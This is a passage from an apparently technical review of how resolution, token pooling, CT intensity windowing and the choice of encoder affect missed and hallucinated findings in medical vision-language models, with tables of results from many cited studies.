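| 518 pixels | 0.7 mm | 7 pixels | 9.5 mm |
| 896 pixels | 0.4 mm | 13 pixels | 5.5 mm |

MedGemma works at 896 pixels, but other models differ. *HEDGE* (2025) lists 336 pixels for LLaVA-Med, while Qwen2.5-VL adapts the resolution to the image and keeps a variable number of visual tokens.

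At 896 pixels, one patch is about as wide as the nodule. After MedGemma's pooling, each visual token covers a square about 22 mm wide. The nodule fills only 4% of that square, and the same token also has to encode the ribs and blood vessels around it.

When a scan is shrunk to 224 pixels, each patch covers 22 mm, the same as one of MedGemma's tokens, but contains only 196 pixels, while the token summarises 3,136. MedGemma's encoder can therefore detect the nodule before pooling, and the token may still hold some information about it. At 224 pixels, the encoder has to recognise the nodule from a blob three pixels wide.

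The figures for MedGemma slightly overstate its resolution, because it pads each image to a square before resizing it, so the longer side sets the scale. If that side is the film's height, at 420 mm, each pixel covers 0.47 mm, the nodule is 11 pixels across and a visual token covers 26 mm.

Shrinking a scan makes thin lines, such as the edge of the lung in a small pneumothorax, fainter as well as narrower. If the software averages neighbouring pixels, a line 0.5 mm wide can fill a whole pixel when the image is 896 pixels wide but less than a third of one when it is 224 pixels wide, so the line loses more than two-thirds of its contrast.

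CT scans lose detail mainly between slices. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describes slices of at most 512 × 512 pixels, which the software enlarges to 896 × 896 without discarding pixels or adding detail. If a scan has more than 85 slices, the software picks 85 at equal intervals. From 340 slices spaced 1 mm apart, it would take every fourth, and a 2 mm nodule could lie entirely between two of the selected slices. Some studies include several versions of the same scan, processed to bring out different tissues, and these share the 85 slices.

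For microscope slides, the software selects up to 126 tiles of tissue at random. A small tumour outside those tiles is missing from the input, however sharp the tiles are.

### Small findings disappear first

Before vision-language models existed, radiologists had already noticed that shrinking a scan can make a finding hard to see. For *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018), radiologists labeled 13,292 radiographs for a pneumothorax detector. Image-recognition networks commonly used 224- or 256-pixel images at the time, but the radiologists had difficulty seeing the pneumothoraces at those sizes, so the researchers used 512-pixel images instead.

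Their more sensitive detector found 84% of moderate and large pneumothoraces, but 55% when the test also included small ones. Based on the published counts, it found about 40% of the small ones. Shrinking the scans is one possible reason. Another is that the researchers had left small pneumothoraces out of the training set.

Bhat and colleagues tested this more directly by running the same commercial detector at two resolutions. They measured its sensitivity, the share of true findings it located, at a setting that allowed an average of one false positive per four images.

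| Finding | 1,024 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 99% | 93% |
| Pneumothorax | 97% | 43% |

Shrinking the radiographs hardly affected detection of effusions but more than halved detection of pneumothorax. If the researchers did not retrain the detector for small images, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar scale, but that would not easily explain why detection of pneumothorax fell so much more.

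Bhat and colleagues also compared three versions of their model, PatchCLIP, all with 224-pixel images. PatchCLIP matches each patch of an image with text such as "pneumothorax" or "no finding", so it can show where a finding is. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax was 17% with 32-pixel patches, 36% with 16-pixel patches and 70% with 14-pixel patches. They attribute the improvement partly to smaller patches and partly to a larger encoder. The encoder probably contributed more to the rise from 36% to 70%, because the larger one was introduced at that step and 14-pixel patches are only slightly smaller than 16-pixel ones.

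PatchCLIP often missed or misplaced findings smaller than a patch, such as calcifications and small nodules. Its training labels may have contributed, because a patch counted as containing a finding only if the finding covered more than 10% of the patch. On the 350 mm film, a box drawn around a 5 mm nodule fills about 5% of a 22 mm patch, so that patch would have been labelled normal.

Higher resolution can also improve the features themselves. In *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called CheXFound on about a million radiographs at resolutions from 224 to 512 pixels, then trained probes on its features. The table shows how much the probes' AUC improved between the lowest and highest resolutions.

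| Test | Images in the test set | Improvement in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 findings (CXR-LT 24) | 51,775 | 3.3% |
| Five common findings (CheXpert) | 518 | 3.5% |
| Tuberculosis (Shenzhen) | 134 | 3.7% |
| Tuberculosis (Montgomery) | 28 | 10.7% |
| Lung nodules (JSRT) | 50 | 35.8% |

The large gain for nodules fits the arithmetic, but it comes from only 50 images. Increasing the training data from 207,000 radiographs to a million raised the AUC on the same test by 30.7%, so resolution is not the only thing that affects this score. The high-resolution encoders had also been trained for longer than the 224-pixel encoder, because training at high resolution from scratch had failed and the researchers instead continued training the finished 224-pixel encoder.

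The patches were always 16 pixels wide, so a 512-pixel image had 1,024 of them and a 224-pixel image had 196. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the extra pixels or the smaller area per patch made the difference.

### Large findings survive heavy shrinking

Coarse information remains even in tiny images. In *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their training method, MGLL, on portable X-rays at three resolutions. A probe on the encoder's features reached an AUC of 78.8% at 64 pixels, 80.7% at 128 and 83.9% at 512. At 64 pixels, each pixel of the 350 mm film would be 5.5 mm wide, wider than the nodule.

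The test required the model to identify the type of examination, such as a chest or abdominal X-ray, not to detect disease. Identifying the examination often requires only the general shape of the body, yet Li and colleagues take the results as evidence that fine detail matters in medical images. The standard setup also resized every image to 224 pixels. If that applied here too, the encoder did not receive 512 pixels of detail even at the highest setting.

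Average scores for classifying diseases often change little with image resolution. In *MetaChest*, Montalvo-Lezama and Fuentes-Pineda (2026) trained three ordinary image classifiers on chest radiographs and gave each a single score that combined its AUCs for familiar diseases and for diseases learned from only a few examples. The best classifier's score rose from 84.9 at 224 pixels to 85.3 at 768. The smallest classifier's score rose from 81.9 to 83.5 over the same range, then fell to 83.2 at 1,024 pixels.

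Many of the diseases in that study, such as an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumonia, can affect large areas of the film. The familiar diseases included nodules, but these were much rarer than effusions. An average can therefore stay almost the same even if the few small findings become much easier to detect.

More pixels can make a classifier worse. In *Optimizing breast cancer ultrasound diagnosis*, a small network had an AUC of 0.924 with 224-pixel images and 0.909 with 448-pixel ones. The researchers suggest that shrinking removes distracting texture and keeps the features that matter for diagnosis. Ultrasound images contain a lot of speckle, so the result may not apply to radiographs.

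In *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis*, a study of lung disease caused by dust, higher resolution improved accuracy more with the original DICOM files than with JPEG files. Going from 256 to 512 pixels raised accuracy from 90% to 95% with DICOM and from 87% to 89% with JPEG. Extra pixels may be less useful if conversion to JPEG has already removed some of the detail they would show.

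Good training can also outweigh resolution. On a public test set, PatchCLIP located 87% of pneumothoraces at 224 pixels, while a commercial detector at 1,024 pixels located 64%. However, the set contained only 18 cases, and the commercial detector had to meet a stricter standard for box position. On Bhat and colleagues' internal test set, PatchCLIP found 70%, while their own 1,024-pixel detector found 97%.

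### How to spend a fixed number of visual tokens

Vision-language models have a further constraint, because a sharper image usually produces more visual tokens, and the language model can process only so many. Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution Meets Reduction*, studied this trade-off in models that write reports on chest CT scans from CT-RATE and abdominal CT scans from a collection called Merlin. They kept the number of visual tokens constant and compared three ways of preparing the scan:

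- The whole scan, resized to fit the encoder.
- A crop around the lungs for chest scans, or around the body for abdominal scans, which leaves less empty space and so shows the anatomy in finer detail.
- The same crop at a higher resolution, with stronger compression to bring the number of tokens back down.

They tried each with two encoders and five connectors. Primus encodes a scan as a three-dimensional block, while Curia encodes it slice by slice. The language model received 1,728 tokens from Primus or 2,048 from Curia. Cropping improved clinical F1 in 19 of the 20 combinations, by an average of 3.7 points with Primus and 1.1 with Curia. Curia already received slices at close to their original resolution, so cropping could add less.

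Increasing the resolution further lowered the average score by 1.2 points on chest scans and 1.1 on abdominal scans. At this setting, the encoders produced 55,296 or 65,536 features per scan, which the connector compressed by a factor of 32. With most connectors, this compression lost more than the extra detail added. For Primus, higher resolution could also add little detail in the lungs, because the crop already showed them at close to the scan's original resolution.

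The results depended on the connector. With the Perceiver Resampler, which learns what to collect from the whole set of features, Curia's score on abdominal scans rose from 44.4 to 49.0 at the higher resolution. With a connector that joins neighbouring features into one long list, Primus's score on the same scans fell from 42.6 to 33.4.

The higher resolution was particularly useful for small abnormalities such as gallstones and kidney cysts. In one example, the higher-resolution version of the model reported a small gallstone and a cyst that the other version missed. The two versions also used different connectors, so the improvement is not due to resolution alone.

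The researchers measured the effect of compression separately, using cropped scans at the normal resolution. The table shows clinical F1 for Curia. Average pooling averages neighbouring features.

| Scans and connector | 8,192 tokens (no compression) | 2,048 tokens | 512 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, average pooling | 48.5 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 44.7 |
| Chest, Perceiver Resampler | 48.5 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
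| Abdomen, average pooling | 46.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 36.3 |
| Abdomen, Perceiver Resampler | 46.3 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 42.9 |

Plain averaging did slightly better than the more elaborate method on both kinds of scan when compression was mild, but worse when it was stronger, especially on abdominal scans. MedGemma's pooling is a 16-fold reduction, the same as going from 8,192 to 512. Average pooling by that factor lowered Curia's scores by 1.4 points on chest scans and 5.0 on abdominal scans. MedGemma has a different encoder and training, so its losses may be larger or smaller.

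Chest scans may tolerate compression better than abdominal scans because they are scored on 18 abnormalities of the lungs, heart and vessels, many of them large, while abdominal scans are scored on 30 abnormalities across many organs.

Suprijadi and colleagues warn that cropping can also encourage statements about anatomy that is no longer in the image. The chest CT reports describe structures outside the lungs, and a lung crop removes some of these. A model might learn to write that the liver looks normal without ever receiving an image of it, for the same reason that RadTex learned to mention earlier films. The study's clinical score wouldn't reflect this error because it doesn't cover the liver. A sharper view of the lungs can therefore improve the score while the rest of the report becomes less reliable.

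### From a missing detail to an invented finding

Lost detail directly explains omissions, because the model has no visual basis for reporting a small pneumothorax that its features don't capture. In some of Bhat and colleagues' failed cases, PatchCLIP did not locate the pneumothorax and also classified the whole film as "no finding".

For a finding to be invented, the language model must also fill in the missing detail. The figures from Taylor and colleagues show how this could happen. Their detector correctly gave a negative result for 90% of films without a pneumothorax. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds of a moderate or large pneumothorax by about 0.18 (0.16 / 0.90), but the odds of a small one by only about 0.67 (0.60 / 0.90).

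Suppose a request mentions a recent pneumothorax and, from that wording alone, a model gives one a 70% probability. If the visual evidence is as good as the detector's was for larger cases, seeing no pneumothorax lowers the probability to 29%, and the model leaves the finding out. If the evidence is as weak as it was for small cases, the probability falls only to 61%, and a model that always chooses the more likely wording reports a pneumothorax it has not detected. With a low prior, the same lack of detail would lead it to write "no pneumothorax".

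Low resolution doesn't have to increase false positives. In the breast ultrasound study, the 224-pixel classifier made 114 false-positive diagnoses, compared with 286 by radiologists. A classifier's designers can set a strict threshold for reporting disease and adjust it when the images are poor. A vision-language model has no explicit threshold for each finding, so its wording depends more on its training text and the prompt.

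*Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics* offers tentative evidence from vision-language models themselves. Models given the task of detecting brain metastases (cancer that has spread to the brain) on MRI produced many false positives. They received a single slice from each type of MRI image instead of the full scan. The researchers suggest that the missing spatial information may have contributed to the errors, as may the prompt, which asked the models to write a report and check explicitly for disease. The experiment used only one prompt and no full scans, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

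Comparisons of resolution in report-writing models don't settle the question either, because clinical F1 combines missed and invented findings in one score. Suprijadi and colleagues' best system for chest CT had a precision of 52.8% and a recall of 46.7%, so it often made both kinds of error, even with cropped, high-resolution scans. Suprijadi and colleagues don't report separately how resolution affected each kind.

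A cleaner test would shrink each radiograph to 224 pixels, enlarge it to 896, and give the same vision-language model both this blurred copy and the original at 896 pixels. The number of visual tokens would stay the same, and only the detail would change. If the model missed more findings in the blurred copy but invented no more, it would be treating missing detail as normal. A rise in invented findings would show that the model was reporting disease in place of the missing detail, or mistaking blurred anatomy for disease.

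Low resolution does not seem to be the main reason models invent findings. Wang and Li's models often invented effusions and enlarged hearts, which are usually large enough to remain visible after a scan is shrunk, although a small effusion may not be. Low resolution better explains why the same models often missed fractures and pneumothoraces.

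## What is lost when scan intensities are reduced to 256 grey levels?

Reducing a scan's range of intensities can hide a finding of any size, whereas shrinking the scan mainly hides small ones. This happens when the software gives diseased tissue the same grey as the healthy tissue around it.

### From X-ray measurements to grey levels

A DICOM file contains more than a picture. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer*, it also holds the patient's identification number, the type of image and details of the machine. In a CT scan, the pixel values are physical measurements. The scanner's software takes μ, a measure of how strongly each point in the body weakens the X-rays, and converts it to Hounsfield units (HU):

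HU = 1,000 × (μ − μ of water) / (μ of water − μ of air)

On the CT intensity scale, water has a value of 0 and air a value of −1,000. *Interpretable Auto Window Setting for Deep-Learning-Based CT Analysis* (Zhang, Chen and Zhang, 2025) gives the precision of current CT as 12 bits, which allows 4,096 different values. An ordinary 8-bit image allows only 256 per colour channel.

To convert one to the other, software applies an intensity window, the range of scan values that it maps to the visible grey scale. Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2025), in *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT*, define a window by its level L (the centre) and its width W. For an 8-bit image, the calculation for a scan value x is:

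- lower limit = L − W/2, and upper limit = L + W/2
- clipped x = x, or the nearer limit if x lies outside the window
- grey level = 255 × (clipped x − lower limit) / W, rounded to a whole number

All intensities below the window become black, and all those above it become white. Østmo and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the differences among these clipped values, even by brightening the finished image.

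The table shows the grey levels for a hypothetical head CT. The whole-range window runs from −1,024 to 3,071 HU, the brain window from 0 to 80 and the bone window from −450 to 1,050.

| Material | HU | Whole range | Brain window | Bone window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | −1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fat | −90 | 58 | 0 | 61 |
| White matter | 28 | 66 | 89 | 81 |
| Grey matter | 36 | 66 | 115 | 83 |
| Fresh blood | 70 | 68 | 223 | 88 |
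| Calcification | 150 | 73 | 255 | 102 |
| Skull | 950 | 123 | 255 | 238 |

Mapping the whole range to 256 levels gives steps of about 16 HU. Grey and white matter normally differ by about 5 to 10 HU, so they get the same grey or neighbouring greys. The brain window has steps of about 0.3 HU and separates them by 26 levels, but it shows the calcification and the skull as the same white.

### What each window hides

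*RadAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent for chest CT with a tool that applies standard windows and saves slices as 8-bit images. The table lists three of its presets, along with the brain window.

| Window | Range (HU) | Step (HU) | Example of what it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | −1,350 to 150 | 5.9 | A liver tumour 15 HU darker than the liver differs by only two or three levels |
| Mediastinum | −125 to 225 | 1.4 | Air around the lung and the lung itself are both black, which hides a pneumothorax |
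| Bone | −450 to 1,050 | 5.9 | Fresh blood is only about six levels brighter than grey matter |
| Brain | 0 to 80 | 0.3 | The skull is uniformly white, which can hide a fracture |

Window settings are conventions that vary between papers. RadAgent centres its bone window on 300 HU and its mediastinal window on 50 HU, while *Uncovering Latent Pathological Signatures in Pulmonary CT via Cross-Window Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives 250 HU and 20 HU.

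A narrow window works well for a single known target. Østmo and colleagues found that a window chosen for liver tumours helped a network outline them. But a report generator has to describe everything in the scan, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers with many targets often settle for a wide window or the whole intensity range. An agent like RadAgent can switch windows as a radiologist would, if it still has the original scan.

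Clipping can also make different things look alike. In the brain window, a harmless calcification and a dense clot both appear as bright spots. A model that mistakes the calcification for a clot would report a bleed that is not there, even though the bright spot it detected is real.

### Three windows in one colour image

Encoders trained on photographs expect three channels, because a colour photograph stores separate red, green and blue values, usually with 8 bits each. A scan has only one channel. The simplest solution is to copy it three times, as *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) does with chest radiographs. The copies fit the encoder's input format but add no information, so the image still contains at most 256 shades.

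Developers can instead put a different window in each channel. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives this mapping for CT:

| Channel | Range (HU) | Step (HU) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1,024 to 1,024 | 8.0 | Outlines of anatomy, from air-filled lung to dense bone |
| Green | −135 to 215 | 1.4 | Soft tissue, such as the abdominal organs |
| Blue | 0 to 80 | 0.3 | Grey and white matter, fresh bleeding in the head and calcified vessels |

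In the head CT example, white matter becomes (131, 119, 89) in red, green and blue, and grey matter becomes (132, 125, 115). The calcification and the skull, which were the same white in the brain window, become (146, 208, 255) and (246, 255, 255). The encoder therefore receives both the small difference between white and grey matter and the large difference between calcification and bone.

Some detail is still lost. Air-filled lung lies below −135 HU, so it is black in the green and blue channels and varies only in the red, in steps of 8 HU. Metal above 1,024 HU is pure white in all three. An encoder trained only on photographs may also have trouble with these images, because their colours indicate density rather than the colours of real objects.

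MRI values have no fixed physical scale, so MedGemma 1.5's developers map each volume's full range, from lowest value to highest, onto 256 grey levels and copy the result into all three channels. One very bright spot can then leave few levels for the rest of the scan, about 64 if the spot is four times as bright as anything else. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) reduce this risk by clipping the top and bottom 0.5% of the non-zero values before scaling.

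### Comparisons of windows and file formats

Minoccheri, Wittrup and colleagues (2026), in *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography*, compared several ways to fill the three channels for CT scans of the bowel. They adapted BiomedCLIP, the encoder trained on figures from medical papers, and used its features to classify scans as normal, possibly abnormal or abnormal. The correct labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports.

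| Content of the three channels | Viewing planes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three windows of one slice | One | 56.8% |
| One window, copied three times | One | 53.8% |
| Three neighbouring slices | One | 51.4% |
| Three windows of one slice | Three | 47.4% |
| No image, always answering "abnormal" | – | 46.4% |

Minoccheri and colleagues conclude that contrast within a slice matters more than covering more of the body, but the evidence is weak. The test set had 125 scans, so the gain from using three windows instead of one amounts to about four scans, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The results also conflict, since the version with three windows and three planes has an accuracy of 47.4% in this comparison, but a model described as having the same settings has 56.8% in a later one.

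They also trained MedGemma to write reports from these scans, but with a single window and neighbouring slices in the channels. The study therefore doesn't show whether three windows would have made the reports more accurate.

*XGLASS* (Glöckler and Ropinski, 2026) came close to a direct test with vision-language models. Its method picks the CT slices most likely to show a finding, and a model then judges separately whether each slice shows clear signs of it. Judging only the 30 top-ranked slices instead of all 240 raised F1 from 0.288 to 0.414 for MedGemma and from 0.327 to 0.441 for Lingshu, another medical model.

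That test used three windows in the colour channels. Glöckler and Ropinski repeated it with a single wide window copied into all three channels, and report the same trend. However, the scores they quote for the repeat, 0.414 and 0.441, are identical to those in the main test. Two different renderings are unlikely to give the same F1 for both models, so the figures may have come from the original run. Either way, they are not a reliable estimate of how much the window matters.

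The study also compared windows for the network that selects the slices, which works from a flattened front view of the scan. The network's top ten slices included at least one relevant slice in 46.2% of test cases with a lung window, 51.9% with a soft-tissue window and 56.3% with a wide one. On the validation cases, the soft-tissue window did slightly better than the wide one (57.2% against 55.9%), so only the lung window was consistently worse.

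*Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis*, the study of dust-related lung disease, reports the largest difference between file formats. At the same image size, accuracy was higher with DICOM than with JPEG, by 3 percentage points at 256 pixels and 6 points at 512.

Extra grey levels could plausibly help here, because the disease can appear as faint spots less than 1.5 mm across. But the formats differed in more than the number of grey levels. The 16-bit DICOM images had no JPEG compression, and the conversion to JPEG may also have changed the brightness and contrast. The researchers trained a separate network for each condition and give few details of how they prepared the JPEGs. The system was an image classifier, so it could not write a hallucinated finding.

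Compression need not be the main problem. *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024) reports that compressing training scans by up to 20 times did not make networks worse at outlining structures. *Influence of the digital file format on radiographic diagnostic in dentistry*, a review, describes JPEG as acceptable for dental radiographs if the compression is not excessive, but notes a lack of comparisons with DICOM.

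### Radiographs and screenshots

Radiographs have no equivalent of Hounsfield units. The same lung can have different pixel values on different machines, so no fixed window suits every radiograph. The DICOM file may store a default window, which *PneumoLLM* (2023) used to prepare radiographs for diagnosing pneumoconiosis. The file may also store a display curve that maps each pixel value to a grey level.

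MIMIC-CXR-JPG uses histogram equalisation instead, so the greys in a lung also depend on the rest of the film, including any black border. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) uses a simple linear stretch for its DICOM films, and cites earlier work by Dapamede and colleagues in which models trained on equalised radiographs overfitted and transferred less well to outside data.

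*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* justifies the reduction partly on the grounds that DICOM files have more depth than the human eye can perceive. That is true of a single view, but a radiologist with the original file can change the window to reveal differences that were invisible before and that cannot be recovered from the JPEG.

Some DICOM radiographs, labelled MONOCHROME1, store greys in reverse, with low values for white. Software that ignores the label produces a negative, with dark bones and white lungs that a model could mistake for fluid-filled ones. In the cross-validation study, researchers corrected the reversed films, then scaled each film from its darkest to its brightest pixel. This scaling has the same weakness as MedGemma's for MRI, since a metal marker on the film can leave fewer greys for the chest.

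A screenshot uploaded to a chat model fixes all these choices, because the model receives 8-bit pixels in whichever window was on the screen. *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* describes a CT image on which GPT-4V, an older model, missed the patient's gallstones and reported a torn spleen with internal bleeding. The cause of these errors is unknown. An unsuitable window can hide gallstones, but it does not explain why the model reported a torn spleen.

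### Does lost contrast lead to invented findings?

Losing intensity information clearly limits what a model can detect. It could plausibly also contribute to hallucinated findings, but there appears to be no published experiment that tests this by giving one vision-language model the same scans in different intensity windows and counting its false findings.

The closest tests change the greys after rendering. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) adjusted the contrast and mid-greys of medical images by factors between 0.80 and 1.25. For each of two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, it collected more than 100 multiple-choice questions on which this changed the answer. That number is the size of a test set, so it can't be read as an error rate, and a changed answer need not be a false finding. *CoDA* (2026) combines changes to the window, display curve and number of grey levels with resizing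 and compression, so a drop in accuracy under the full combination can't be attributed to the window.

In *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026) checked whether findings survived preprocessing. They inserted artificial lung nodules into 55 CT scans and measured how much each model's score for "yes, there is a nodule" changed. As a control, they made sham edits that added the same noise in the same place but no nodule. In four of the seven models, the nodules changed the score no more than the sham edits did.

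Windowing and resizing had not removed the nodules from the images those four models received. Koser and colleagues divided each nodule's total effect on the preprocessed pixel values by the noise. For nodules of 8 mm or more, the ratio was above 3 for three of the models and above 40 for CT-CHAT. At a ratio of 3, an ideal detector shown the scan with and without the nodule would pick the one with the nodule about 98% of the time.

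The choice of window might still matter for fainter nodules. Only Qwen3-VL, which received a lung window, responded consistently to the faintest nodules (−700 HU) when they were at least 20 mm wide. In MedGemma 1.5's input, such a nodule shows up only in the red channel. But the two models differ in many other ways, and faint nodules at least 12 mm wide were detectable in every model's input.

The control edit for pneumothorax added noise to the lung but no air outside it. It still raised the pneumothorax score in up to 73% of comparisons for MedGemma 1.5 and up to 77% for NV-Reason-CT. A slight change in grey texture can therefore push a model towards a finding that is not there, although a higher score does not always change its answer from "no" to "yes".

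Poor contrast does not explain every error. Mayer and colleagues added noise to their images of normal and unusual anatomy and lowered the contrast and resolution. Even at a quarter of the original contrast, the models still did worse on unusual anatomy by about the same margin. If poorer images of the unusual cases had caused that gap, degrading both sets should have changed it.

Models also produce many false findings when they receive more than one window. Erickson and Salehi took up to 48 slices, spaced 5 mm apart, from each of 100 chest CT scans. They rendered each slice in a lung window and a mediastinal window and asked about 18 findings. Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 88% of the questions, but the findings were present in only 17% of cases. Even if it detected every true finding, 71% of its answers were false positives.

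The scoring method contributed to Qwen3.8-27B's false positives, because one "yes" on any slice counted as a "yes" for the whole scan. With 48 independent slices, a false-positive rate of just 4% per slice would produce a false finding in about 86% of healthy scans. But Clef, a version of Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned to return probabilities instead of text, answered "yes" to only 19% of the questions with the same images and scoring rule. It was also better at ranking scans with a finding above those without (AUC 0.749, compared with 0.668 for Qwen3.8-27B). Missing grey levels therefore can't explain most of Qwen3.8-27B's false positives, since Clef avoided them with the same pixels.

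## Do encoders trained on radiology images help?

Vision-language models often write better reports when their encoder was trained on radiology images rather than photographs. But in many of the comparisons, the models also differ in image size or amount of training data, and few of the comparisons include a count of hallucinated findings.

An encoder's features depend on its training as well as on the pixels. Two visibly different radiographs can get nearly the same features if detecting the difference did not help the encoder do its training task.

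### How encoders learn

The main families of encoder differ in what they learn from.

| Training material | Example | What training rewards | What it gives little reason to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and captions | CLIP | Matching a picture with its caption | Subtle differences between two X-rays |
| Biomedical figures and captions | BiomedCLIP | Matching a figure with its caption | Details that captions leave out |
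| Scans and reports | LLaVA-Rad's encoder | Matching a scan with its report | Findings that radiologists don't mention |
| Images alone | DINOv2 (photographs), RAD-DINO (mostly radiographs) | Giving two altered copies of one image the same features | Whatever the alterations change |

The first three encoders use contrastive training, which needs text. RAD-DINO (spelled RADDINO in Liu and colleagues' blank-image test) learned from 838,336 images without text. In this text-free training, developers make two altered copies of each image, for example by changing the crop and brightness, and train the network to produce matching features for both.

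A fracture that radiologists rarely mention can still influence such features, because the training doesn't use reports. But the training also doesn't mark the fracture as more important than the position of the patient's arms. If one crop cuts off a small nodule, training pushes the features of the crops with and without the nodule closer together.

### Why similar reports can lead to similar features

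The earlier formula for contrastive training on figures and captions covered only the image-to-text half. For a batch of N pairs, the full loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the features of image i and its text, scaled so that their similarity xᵢ·yᵢ is 1 for a perfect match. The factor t is 1/τ from the earlier formula, so a larger t makes small differences in similarity count for more. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for an image, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for a text.

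Suppose film A shows an old rib fracture, film B shows none, and both reports read "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality." The two reports have the same features, so the first fraction for film A has the same term twice in its denominator and cannot exceed one half. The second fractions for the two films are best balanced when both films match the sentence equally well. The loss never compares film A with film B directly, so recording the fracture does not reduce it.

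Reports that differ by one phrase are only slightly better. If the text features of two such reports have a similarity of 0.98, and film A's image features match its own report perfectly, they also have a similarity of 0.98 to film B's report. With t = 10, the model gives the right report a probability of only 55%, against 45% for the other. With t = 100, the split is 88% to 12%, so training can separate such films if t is large and both are in the same batch. Training also updates the text encoder, which may move the two reports' features further apart.

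In *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-Rad's encoder on 697,435 pairs of radiographs and text from seven collections. Five of the collections had labels but no reports, so the researchers used templates to generate text from the labels. One of these supplied 10,000 films labelled only for whether foreign objects were present. The templates offer eight sentences for a positive label and seven for a negative one, so each of those films probably shares its text with several hundred others.

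Two images with identical summary features can still give the language model different information. Contrastive training usually compares one summary of the whole image with the text, but models like LLaVA-Rad pass the features of every patch to the language model, and a patch can retain a detail that the summary has lost.

### LLaVA-Rad's encoder comparison

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-Rad with different encoders. They kept the encoders frozen and trained the connector and language model to write reports. The table shows each version's scores on MIMIC-CXR. Clinical F1 covers 14 findings, and RadGraph F1 measures agreement on findings, anatomy and the relations between them.

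| Encoder | Clinical F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.8 | 26.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | 49.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaVA-Rad's encoder, before any radiology training | 55.6 | 28.9 |
| The same, trained on MIMIC-CXR only | 55.5 | 29.6 |
| The same, trained on all seven collections | 57.3 | 29.4 |

The full encoder, trained on all seven collections, beat CLIP by 7.5 points of clinical F1. Radiology training accounted for only 1.7 of those points, because the version without it was already 5.8 points ahead of CLIP. Training on MIMIC-CXR alone did not improve clinical F1.

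The encoder's starting point most likely explains the larger gap. According to the methods, LLaVA-Rad's encoder began as DINOv2, which had been trained on 142 million general images, and received radiographs at 518 pixels instead of the usual 224 or 336. But according to a passage in the results, the MIMIC-CXR version was trained further from BiomedCLIP. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where BiomedCLIP scores six points lower than the version with no radiology training.

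If the methods are right, an encoder never trained on radiographs did much better than BiomedCLIP, which was trained on millions of biomedical figures. Resolution, training without text and the choice of network could each have contributed. BiomedCLIP's noisy captions may also have held it back, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

The last three rows are the fairest comparison because they share a starting point and image size. They suggest that radiology training helps a little when the material is varied enough.

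Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also had GPT-4 count six kinds of error in reports, including false findings. LLaVA-Rad made fewer errors than LLaVA-Med, which made fewer than the general model LLaVA. The models differ in their training reports as well as their encoders, so the counts don't show how much the encoder contributed. Their comparison of encoders gives only overall scores.

### Medical encoders in later models

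ClinFusion, a medical model from July 2026, combines several encoders. Yuan and colleagues added one specialist encoder at a time to its general-purpose encoder and trained each version on the same data.

| Added encoder | Original training | Average on image questions | Average on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical images and text | 64.8 | 26.6 |
| DINOv2 | General images, no text | 64.5 | 27.8 |
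| ConvNeXt | General images | 64.1 | 27.9 |

MedSigLIP, the medical encoder, did best at answering questions and worst at writing reports. The differences were small, and Yuan and colleagues trained all the encoders further on medical images, which probably reduced the advantage MedSigLIP had from its earlier medical training.

How the encoders were connected affected report scores more than which encoder was added. With DINOv2 and ConvNeXt together, the report score was 28.8 when one encoder's features enriched the other's in sequence and 27.3 when the model combined them in parallel. Yuan and colleagues chose the sequential version for the final system, so both of its specialist encoders for two-dimensional images began as general-purpose encoders.

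Switching off the model's dedicated encoder for three-dimensional scans lowered its average report score on CT from 15.7 to 11.7. But the model was trained to write reports with that encoder on, so some of the drop may come from losing an input it relied on. A version trained without the encoder might have compensated.

Liu and colleagues got equally mixed results when they compared chest X-ray encoders. They paired five encoders with DistilGPT-2, trained them on MIMIC-CXR, and tested them on 2,955 cases from another collection, IU X-ray. SembScore compares the overall pattern of diseases in two reports. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

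| Encoder | Original training data | RadGraph | SembScore | 1/RadCliQ-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 15.3 million images with text | 0.228 | 0.473 | 0.911 |
| AFLoc | 220,000 images with reports | 0.230 | 0.524 | 0.976 |
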